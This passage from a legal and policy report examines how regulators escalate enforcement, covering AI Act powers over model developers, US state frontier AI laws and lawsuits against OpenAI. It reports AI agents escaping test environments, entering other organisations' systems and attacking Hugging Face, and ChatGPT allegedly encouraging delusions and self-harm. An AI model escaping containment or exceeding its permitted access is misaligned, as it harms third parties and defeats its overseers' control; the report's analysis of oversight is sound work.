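Enforcement also differs between regulators in the same country. Consumer Action's *Regulator watch*, a comparison of Australian consumer protection agencies, found that some had increased their enforcement and others had not. Those agencies worked within the same national legal system, which suggests that leadership and resources matter too.

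If defeats make regulators cautious, their fines should fall after a defeat. The ICO appears to fit, since its first fine was reduced before the period in which critics called it lenient. But Edwards became commissioner a few months after that reduction, and he believed in engagement for its own sake, so the leniency may have come from his views rather than the defeat. His predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, warned that under his approach smaller companies were beginning to think "there's no fines coming our way" (Figueiredo, 2024), which means they were beginning to doubt that the ICO would use the penalties at the top of the pyramid.

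The Commission was still willing to impose a large fine after its worst recent defeat, in January 2022, when the General Court annulled its €1.06 billion fine on Intel. Two years later it fined Apple about €1.8 billion, its first antitrust fine on the company, for restricting what music streaming apps could tell their users about cheaper subscriptions. According to the law firm commentary on LexBlog, only €40 million of this came from the usual calculation. The Commission added the rest as a lump sum for deterrence. A regulator preoccupied with the courts would probably not have imposed a fine about 45 times the amount its usual calculation produced.

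The case is especially informative because the DMA bans the same kind of conduct, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Apple 1.8 billion for anti-competitive App Store rules* explains. A year later, the Commission fined Apple €500 million under the DMA. The company, the regulator and the courts were the same, so the prospect of court review cannot explain why the second fine was so much smaller. The length of the breach might explain it, since Apple had restricted music apps for almost ten years but had breached the DMA for about 13 months. Per year of breach, the DMA fine was more than twice as large, although it covered all kinds of apps and not only music.

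Large fines under new laws also count against the idea that regulators are lenient until the rules are settled. In January 2019, eight months after the GDPR took effect, France's data protection regulator fined Google about $57 million. It was by far the largest GDPR fine until then, and Google announced within days that it would appeal (Meyer, 2019, *Google Appeals $57 Million Privacy Fine in Europe*). France's highest administrative court upheld the full amount in 2020. The fine was still less than 0.1% of Google's yearly sales, so whether the regulator started high depends on whether the fine is measured in dollars or as a share of sales.

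Google's fine over the Play store allows a rough test of whether the DMA's newness kept early fines low. Google broke the same rule as Apple, but the law was 15 months older by the time Google was fined. If the law's newness had been the main reason for Apple's low fine, Google's should probably have been higher, but it was €70 million lower. Google's conduct may have been less serious, or American pressure may have kept the fine down. The published decisions would help to separate these possibilities only if they showed how the Commission calculated each fine.

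A more direct test may come from Luxembourg, where the data protection regulator has to decide again whether to fine Amazon. The judges annulled its first fine without objecting to the amount. If the regulator corrects its analysis and imposes a similar fine, it will have learned from the defeat to give better reasons. A much smaller fine would suggest that it has also become more cautious, unless it attributes the reduction to Amazon's compliance or a finding of slight negligence.

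## The AI Act's enforcement steps for model developers

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. The AI Act gives it powers ranging from requesting information to taking a model off the market, and it can skip most of the steps in between. In its first case, about OpenAI and Anthropic, it had only requested information by early December 2026. The Commission's own procedural rules provide for urgent orders before a case opens and mention daily penalties, but the legal basis for both is weak.

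### The duties and who enforces them

Developers' duties began in 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to Tech Policy Press. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information about it to the companies that build products on it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of serious harm across the EU. The Commission's examples, quoted by Fortune (2026), include chemical and biological incidents and loss of control.

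The Commission alone supervises model developers, whereas it shares enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) with national authorities. It delegates this supervision to its AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). National authorities can ask the Commission to act where this is "necessary and proportionate". A case can also start with a complaint from a company that has built a product on the model, or with an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July 2026 (European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)).

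### From a letter to a recall

The Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. *Article 91* (European Commission) requires each request to state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. If the Scientific Panel wants the information for its own work, the request must also be "necessary and proportionate".

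A model developer has to answer the Commission's requests, unlike a company that receives a simple request under the DSA. The maximum fine for ignoring a request is 3% of turnover, the same as for breaking the AI Act's other rules. If Plover, the imaginary video platform with €10 billion in yearly sales, developed its own model and ignored a request, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million, compared with €100 million for a false answer under the DSA.

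According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may test a model to evaluate its developer's compliance only when the information it requested is insufficient. This is one of the few points where the Act fixes the order of steps. But the AI Office can investigate systemic risks without requesting information first. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

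The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, and make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. But the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission would struggle to justify asking for the weights if it only wanted to know whether a developer had kept its documentation up to date.

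Outside experts can do the testing. The Commission must check their ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the past 12 months, and the developer can raise concerns about their independence.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, so these requests work much like corrective orders.

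The conditions for these measures do not match their severity. The Commission can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Read literally, the Act sets no such condition for a recall, so the Commission could take a model off the market without evaluating it. The necessity test should narrow this gap, because a court would ask why better safeguards would not have worked as well as a recall. The Commission would find that hard to answer if it had never evaluated the model.

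The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests information, access to a model or a measure. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to adopt safeguards during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and declare the matter closed. Developers of less powerful models do not have this option.

| Step | Main condition | Does the Act require an earlier step? |
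|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluation of compliance | The information gathered is insufficient | Yes, a request for information |
| Evaluation of systemic risk | The model is one with systemic risk | No |
| Safeguards against a systemic risk | Serious and substantiated concern | Yes, an evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate | No |
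| Fine | Intentional or negligent breach | Yes, preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

### Fines and the code of practice

The fixed ceiling of €15 million matters only for smaller companies, because it equals 3% of turnover for a company with €500 million in yearly sales:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

Below that level, the fixed sum applies, so a start-up with sales of €20 million could in theory lose three-quarters of its yearly revenue. In the Act's rules on AI products, the ceiling for small companies is the lower of the two figures. The article on model developers has no equivalent, so a small developer would have to rely on proportionality for a lower fine.

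The article requires proportionality twice. The Commission must take "due account" of it when weighing the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

The Act also requires the Commission to consider any commitments that the developer has made in a code of practice. The code for general-purpose models, completed in 2025, is voluntary and describes in detail how a developer can meet its duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Act does not say whether signing must lower a fine, or by how much. A developer that followed the code and still broke a rule could reasonably expect a reduction, because it had taken its duties seriously. But if a developer promised to secure its test environments and then neglected them, the promise would help the Commission show that the developer knew what the law expected, which might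 make negligence easier to prove.

### Opening and closing a case

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its powers. It lets the Commission open proceedings that may lead to a fine, and use its other powers before it does so. A developer could therefore face questions, an evaluation and even a recall without the Commission formally opening a case.

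Once the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer has at least 21 days to reply. The March 2026 draft had allowed only 14, according to the law firm CMS's note *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Three weeks is still short for a dispute about how an AI model behaves, but the Commission can extend the deadline, as it did twice for X under the DSA. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence.

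The developer receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file but must not share it with their client.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them if the developer gave misleading information or broke its commitments, or if the measures did not work. It can also reopen them if the model's systemic risks change significantly, even when the developer has kept its commitments.

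The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. This period restarts if the Commission requests information, requests access to the model, invites the developer to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. However, the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a decision is before the EU courts. If a breach ends on 1 March 2027 and the Commission first requests information on 1 March 2031, it has until 1 March 2036 to impose a fine. A second request in 2035 would extend the deadline only to 1 March 2037.

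This removes one possible reason for the Commission to rush to a fine. It can begin with letters and talks without using up the time it has to punish the breach.

### Urgent orders before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The conditions resemble those in the DSA, but the urgent risk can be to any public interest the AI Act protects, such as health or safety. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, so a developer's first formal contact with the Commission could be a ban, as OpenAI's was with the Italian regulator in 2023.

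Judging by the wording of the two laws, it is doubtful that the Commission could give itself the power to ban a model throughout the EU. The Commission can adopt implementing acts to settle how an EU law will operate in practice, but it cannot add essential powers that the legislature left out. It based this regulation on two provisions of the AI Act, one that lets it decide how evaluations work and one that lets it adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. A ban is not a way of evaluating a model or a procedural safeguard, and the Commission would order it before any proceedings for a fine had begun.

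The DSA itself, which the European Parliament and the member states adopted, contains the power to order interim measures. It also requires the measures to run for a specified period, whereas Article 5(3) sets no time limit. The preamble of the implementing regulation explains its rules on evaluations, replies, access to the file and time limits, but does not mention interim measures.

The Commission's best defence is that Article 93 of the AI Act already lets it restrict a model, and that Article 5(3) only explains how to use that power in an emergency. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), offers some support because it gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. Under that article, a company can normally comment before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards.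 The legislature therefore seems to have expected that the Commission might sometimes have to restrict a model quickly.

If this defence is right, the Commission would be safer relying on Article 93 directly and showing that the restriction was necessary and appropriate. It would also have a clearer way to punish disobedience, because the AI Act allows fines for refusing a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

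A developer could ask the General Court to annul the order and to suspend it while the case continued. The judges might decide that the order had no legal basis and not consider whether it was proportionate.

### Whether the Commission can charge by the day

The rules on periodic penalty payments are just as unclear. The AI Act's article on model developers lets the Commission impose *fines*. A later sentence explains how to set "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the implementing regulation sets time limits for both. But no provision expressly allows the Commission to charge a model developer by the day, or specifies when it may do so or how much it may charge.

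The AI Act's mention of periodic penalty payments is a weak basis for imposing a penalty that can accumulate to a very large sum. A lawyer for the Commission could argue that the legislature mentioned these payments because it meant to allow them. But the same article gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines without extending it to periodic penalties, which suggests that the mention is a drafting mistake.

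The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, further weakens the Commission's position. The amendments cover AI systems, which are products such as chatbots, not the models inside them. They let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company also developed the model, and they expressly allow periodic penalties. They list seven purposes for these penalties, cap them at 5% of average daily turnover and give the courts unlimited jurisdiction over the amount. The legislature did not change the article on model developers. This probably means that the Commission cannot impose periodic penalties on model developers and that an implementing regulation cannot fill the gap.

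Suppose the AI Office orders Plover to fix a fault in its chatbot, and Plover refuses for 100 days. The periodic penalties could reach:

100 × €1.37 million = €137 million.

If the fault were in the model and Plover refused a measure requested under Article 93, the Commission could fine it up to €300 million. But it would first have to send preliminary findings, wait at least three weeks for a reply and write a decision. If Plover still refused, the Commission would probably have to repeat the process to fine it again. Plover would pay nothing for each further day of delay until the Commission finished that second case.

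### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

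In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

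Five days earlier, the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting about loss of control of AI models, according to the European Commission's page about the panel. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the experts that the first requests had gone to the developers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

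On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or delay until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", and dates the requests about the incidents to October. If proceedings open in December, the Commission will have taken about two months to move from those requests to a formal case, roughly as long as it took with X.

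OpenAI's incidents took place before 2 August. The developers' duties already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. This may cause a problem, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. OpenAI could argue that the Act provided for no penalty in July 2026. This, too, is an inference from the legal texts. The Commission could avoid the problem by basing its case on failings that continued after 2 August, such as inadequate risk assessment or security.

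### Whether the Act covers testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. He said its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

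An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. OpenAI's incident also affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the testing exemption depends on whether the developer was testing an unreleased model, not on who was affected.

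Stanciuc reports another argument from people familiar with the inquiry, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. This argument looks stronger, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act never applied before release. On this view, the breach is the developer's neglect of that duty, and the escape is evidence of it.

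The Commission would still have to connect the escaped model to one on the EU market. It might show that the developer used the same inadequate safety procedures for both, or that it later released the model without considering what the escape had revealed. If the escaped model never went on sale and was unrelated to any that did, the Commission would struggle to overcome Scannell's reading.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception does not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside the laboratory, to collect data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

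If the Commission lost this argument, a court could annul even a small fine. The Rome court that annulled OpenAI's Italian fine for lack of competence did not consider the amount. The uncertainty also makes negligence harder to prove, since a developer can say that informed lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied to its tests. But both companies have answered the requests, so the Commission can keep gathering facts before it has to settle whether the Act applies.

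### What a proportionate response could include

If the replies are incomplete, the Commission could ask more questions or evaluate the models. Its procedural rules cover the infrastructure that hosts a model, so an evaluation could examine how the company contains the model as well as what the model can do. An evaluation would be much more intrusive than another letter, but the Commission might not learn from a letter whether the containment works.

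A recall would be easy to criticise. Regulators' heaviest measures tend to be open to challenge on necessity, but here a recall might fail even the simpler test of suitability. These models escaped while their developers were testing them, and a developer can still test a model it cannot sell. Taking the model off the market would hurt customers without making the next test safer. A recall would make sense only if customers could trigger the same behaviour in the released model and the developer had no quick way to prevent it.

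Binding commitments fit the problem better. OpenAI and Anthropic could commit to having outside experts check their test environments and to reporting any escape to the AI Office within a set time. Companies can voluntarily make commitments about testing even if the Commission could not have ordered them, so the dispute over the exemption would not have to be settled. Commitments would also be quicker, because the Commission does not have to evaluate a model before accepting them.

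The drawback is that the Act does not expressly list breaking a commitment as a reason to fine a model developer, although the Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure. If that argument failed, the Commission would have to reopen the case and prove the original infringement, which would revive the dispute over the exemption. For AI systems, the July 2026 amendments expressly allow fines for broken commitments.

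The Commission could also fine the companies for what has already happened. In their favour, both disclosed the incidents, and the law is new, which the Commission counted as a mitigating factor for X and Apple. Against them, their models entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, and the companies had a year to prepare between the start of their duties and the start of enforcement. A fine could still deter other developers after both companies have improved their containment, but it should not be so large that developers would rather hide the next escape than report it.

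### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as one of the very large services, which have the strictest duties. Those duties begin in December 2026, four months after designation. OpenAI therefore faces a second set of escalating enforcement steps, with fines capped at 6% of turnover instead of the AI Act's 3%.

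The Commission has a firm legal basis under the Digital Services Act (DSA) for interim measures and periodic penalty payments, whose basis under the AI Act is doubtful. However, it can use these DSA powers only for breaches of the DSA, which covers the risks a service creates for its users and society. The DSA could therefore apply to a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, but probably not to a model that escapes from a test before release.

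The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a fault in a model makes the service built on it unsafe. If an AI system is a very large service or part of one, officials should start with the company's DSA risk assessment, according to the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, but the AI Office can still investigate separately. Officials can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees.

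They must also avoid punishing a company twice for the same conduct, and must consider earlier fines so that the total remains proportionate. Suppose Plover's own model powers a chatbot on its platform, and a single fault breaches both laws. The two caps add up to:

€600 million + €300 million = €900 million.

If the Commission has already fined Plover €200 million under the DSA, it must take that fine into account before it fines Plover for the same fault under the AI Act. But the preamble refers only to fines imposed "through a final decision". If that excludes a fine still before the courts, Plover might have to wait years for the first fine to count.

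## American state laws with low fixed fines

California, New York and Illinois cap a frontier developer's fine for a first violation at $1 million, whatever the company's size, which is so low that a court would have little reason to reduce it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission and then the judges have to find a proportionate amount below 3% of turnover. The three state legislatures largely settled what is proportionate in advance by setting low caps. But these caps do not limit what a developer can lose under other laws, and by early December 2026 at least ten states had sued OpenAI.

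### What the laws penalise

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on "large" developers, which have over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

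California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about its risks. The penalty clause does not cover smaller developers, although they must also report incidents.

The penalty clause of New York's RAISE Act, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists the same four failures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a fifth: skipping the yearly independent audit that large developers will need from 2028.

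| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
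| Does the penalty clause let a court order a developer to stop? | No | No | No |

The attorney general has to ask a court for the penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. A judge therefore sets the amount, as in Australia, instead of reviewing a figure that a regulator has chosen.

Illinois has one exception. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This looks like a licensing system with a ban behind it, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. If a developer does not file, the state's emergency management agency can charge it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A developer that ignored the rule for a year would owe:

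365 × $1,000 = $365,000.

New York also charges $1,000 a day for not filing disclosures, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

### Counting violations

None of the three penalty clauses defines what counts as a single violation. Suppose Plover, the imaginary video platform, develops a frontier model. Plover's framework requires a safety test before each release, and the company skips the test for ten releases. A judge in California could treat this as one failure to follow the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as ten failures, with a maximum of $10 million.

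In New York and Illinois, ten violations could cost much more:

$1 million + 9 × $3 million = $28 million.

This assumes that the second skipped test counts as a "subsequent" violation. Plover would argue that the higher maximum applies only after a court has penalised it once, because the legislature wanted to punish companies that ignore a first penalty. On that reading, the maximum for all ten would be $10 million. The wording allows either interpretation.

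Meta's $25 million penalty in Washington state showed that how violations are counted can matter more than the maximum fine for each one. The constitutional ban on excessive fines did little to help Meta and would probably do little to help an AI developer.

The first ruling on this point could influence courts in all three states, because their penalty clauses use nearly the same words. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services might answer the question sooner, since it can issue regulations and guidance, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

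### A million dollars compared with 3% of revenue

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was reportedly about $13 billion. The table compares a company of that size with one that barely counts as large.

| | $500 million in yearly revenue | $13 billion in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| $3 million as a share of revenue | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Time needed to take in $1 million | 17.5 hours | 40 minutes |
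| 3% of revenue | $15 million | $390 million |
| Number of $1 million fines that equal 3% | 15 | 390 |

The smaller company would face the AI Act's fixed ceiling of €15 million, which is slightly more than $15 million at recent exchange rates.

Under a fixed cap, the maximum fine is a smaller share of revenue for larger developers. The penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation cannot exceed 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. For OpenAI, the share would be far smaller.

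In practice, the gap between the two systems is probably smaller than their maximums suggest. If the Commission fined OpenAI the same share of revenue as it fined Apple under the Digital Markets Act, about 0.15%, the fine would be:

0.0015 × $13 billion = $19.5 million.

That is about 20 times California's maximum for one violation, not 390 times.

### How the caps became so low

Legislators in California and New York first proposed much higher penalties. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. For a first violation, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million.

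SB 53 originally set a maximum fine of $10 million. A California Legislature analysis lists the cut to $1 million among the amendments that narrowed the bill. New York first enacted maximums of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor had pressed for lower penalties. It called the resulting stakes "modest".

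SB 53 opens with the legislature's reasons for passing it, which include balancing the technology's benefits against its risks, making developers' reporting more consistent, and sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. None of these reasons explains why the maximum penalty should be $1 million, but a small penalty fits a law that mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

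Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's legislators also brought their law closer to California's. Similar laws are easier for a developer to follow, but copying also spreads a low cap on fines between states. Where the two earlier laws differed, Illinois generally chose the stricter version, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but the stricter penalty was New York's, which had already been reduced.

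Low penalties may have made the laws easier to pass. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. Critics see such compromises as giving in to the companies. Winshell (2025) wrote in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53.

These penalties are low because of political bargaining. Fear of losing in court does not appear in any of these accounts, and judges would have had little reason to strike down a $10 million maximum for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The penalties are therefore evidence that small fines do not always reflect the prospect of judicial review.

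### Whether $1 million is enough

Whether a low fixed fine deters a developer depends on how much the developer would save by breaking the law. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident costs a large company very little, so a fine of $1 million could easily exceed the saving.

Following the framework can cost much more than the fine. Suppose Plover's framework requires it to test a new model for two more weeks before release, and each week of delay costs $10 million in lost sales. Plover would save $20 million by skipping the tests and risk a fine of $1 million, so the fine alone would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

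Raising the maximum might not solve this problem. A developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If breaking the framework could cost 3% of revenue, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to remove specific promises from it. A low fine at least makes such promises less risky. The argument for a higher maximum is stronger for misleading statements and unreported incidents, because a developer cannot make either one legal by rewriting its framework.

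Publicity can add to the penalty. When the attorney general sues, customers and investors learn that the state thinks a developer has broken its safety promises, which may worry the company more than the fine. But California does not release incident reports as public records, and its yearly summaries will not name the companies. The public may therefore learn of a violation only if the attorney general sues or someone else reveals it.

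### Court orders

New York's original law let the attorney general seek an injunction, a corrective court order backed by the power to punish disobedience (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1422*, 2026). The amended penalty clause provides only for fines.

The states can still use other laws to stop dangerous conduct. SB 53 and the Illinois law both preserve the remedies available under those laws. New York's attorney general can use an older statute to ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. The state used that statute in its fraud case against Donald Trump.

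California has also obtained safety promises without a court order. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so the state had a say in its plan to restructure. After an investigation of about 18 months, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety and use its charitable assets properly (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). He could not have required these concessions from a developer that had always been an ordinary company.

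### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California responded in steps after OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena at the end of September, and sued on 16 November.

A coalition of 15 states had separately demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

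The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the court agrees, the state can use those answers as evidence that a milder step did not work.

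The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It generally must involve either death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An attack on another company's computers might not qualify, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it.

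SB 53 could still apply if OpenAI broke its own framework, and the state does allege that it ignored its internal policies. Suppose a court found 80 separate violations, one for each loss of control. The maximum penalty would be:

80 × $1 million = $80 million.

That is about 0.6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and SB 53 does not expressly give the court power to order safer testing.

The older laws do give it that power. Under the unfair competition law, a court can forbid a harmful business practice and impose up to $2,500 per violation. This maximum is 400 times lower than SB 53's, but a company can commit a great many violations by misleading its customers. If a judge counted 100,000 misled customers as one violation each, the maximum would be:

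100,000 × $2,500 = $250 million.

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory leaking poison into a river. A court can order whoever is responsible to remove the danger. California wants to treat OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance. OpenAI could argue that an order should go no further than needed, and so should not halt all tests if better containment would protect the public. The court would then have to consider milder alternatives, as European judges do under the necessity test.

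### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

A state does not need a frontier AI law to sue a developer. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits and used the same lawyers. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so OpenAI must defend against many of the same claims in nine state courts.

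The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. They say the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted with violence and suicide or failed to discourage them. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Several of these complaints resemble earlier ones against social media companies, but the states also cite the Hugging Face attack. Iowa separately makes a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

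OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and said it would keep adding safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

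The reply addresses child protection better than it addresses the claim that OpenAI misled people. The company could have strong safeguards and still have exaggerated them, or have added them too late for some users. Its call for industry-wide rules is easier to defend, because nine courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot, and a competitor with weaker safeguards might never be sued.

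Meta's experience suggests that such suits can become very expensive. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which is 18,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. Newsroom America reports that this kind of suit won $942 million from Meta, so the two reports may be counting different cases. The comparison is also limited because 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

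The new frontier AI laws could make consumer protection suits easier to bring. A state usually has to show that a company misled people, which is hard if the company has said little about safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. If a developer publishes a framework and then ignores it, an attorney general may have a case under consumer protection law as well as a claim for $1 million under SB 53.

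### Breaking the federal commitments

In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. Breaking a commitment does not in itself lead to a fine, but a company could be sued if it told customers it was keeping the commitment. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can also act against deceptive claims.

State law could make a federal commitment enforceable in another way. If a large developer wrote the commitment into its frontier AI framework, breaking it would violate SB 53 and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. California can also let developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own rules, and a developer that chose this option but failed to meet the standard would violate SB 53 too. The standard must come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements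 are about as strict as California's, or stricter, so a voluntary promise would not qualify by itself.

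## Gradual enforcement when the harm could be severe or irreversible

Starting with mild measures makes sense if a regulator can still step in after they fail, but much less so if a single failure could do lasting damage, for example if criminals used an AI model to design a pathogen. EU law does not force a regulator to wait in such a case. Judges have let EU institutions restrict products before anyone had proved them harmful, as long as there was solid evidence of a risk. But for some AI models, such as those the public can already download, even the heaviest measures might come too late to prevent the harm.

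### How much AI could change during one case

The European Commission took just under 24 months to fine X after it opened proceedings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for 24 months, the length would grow about a hundredfold:

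2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 102.

The best public models can now complete tasks that take up to 27 hours. A hundred times that is 2,700 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. The table applies the same rate to shorter periods.

| Period | Example | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | From the ChatGPT bug to Italy's urgent order | About 7% |
| 2 months | From the Commission's questions about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to a possible formal case | About 47% |
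| 12 months | The Digital Markets Act's target for a decision | Tenfold |
| 24 months | From opening proceedings to the fine in X's case | A hundredfold |

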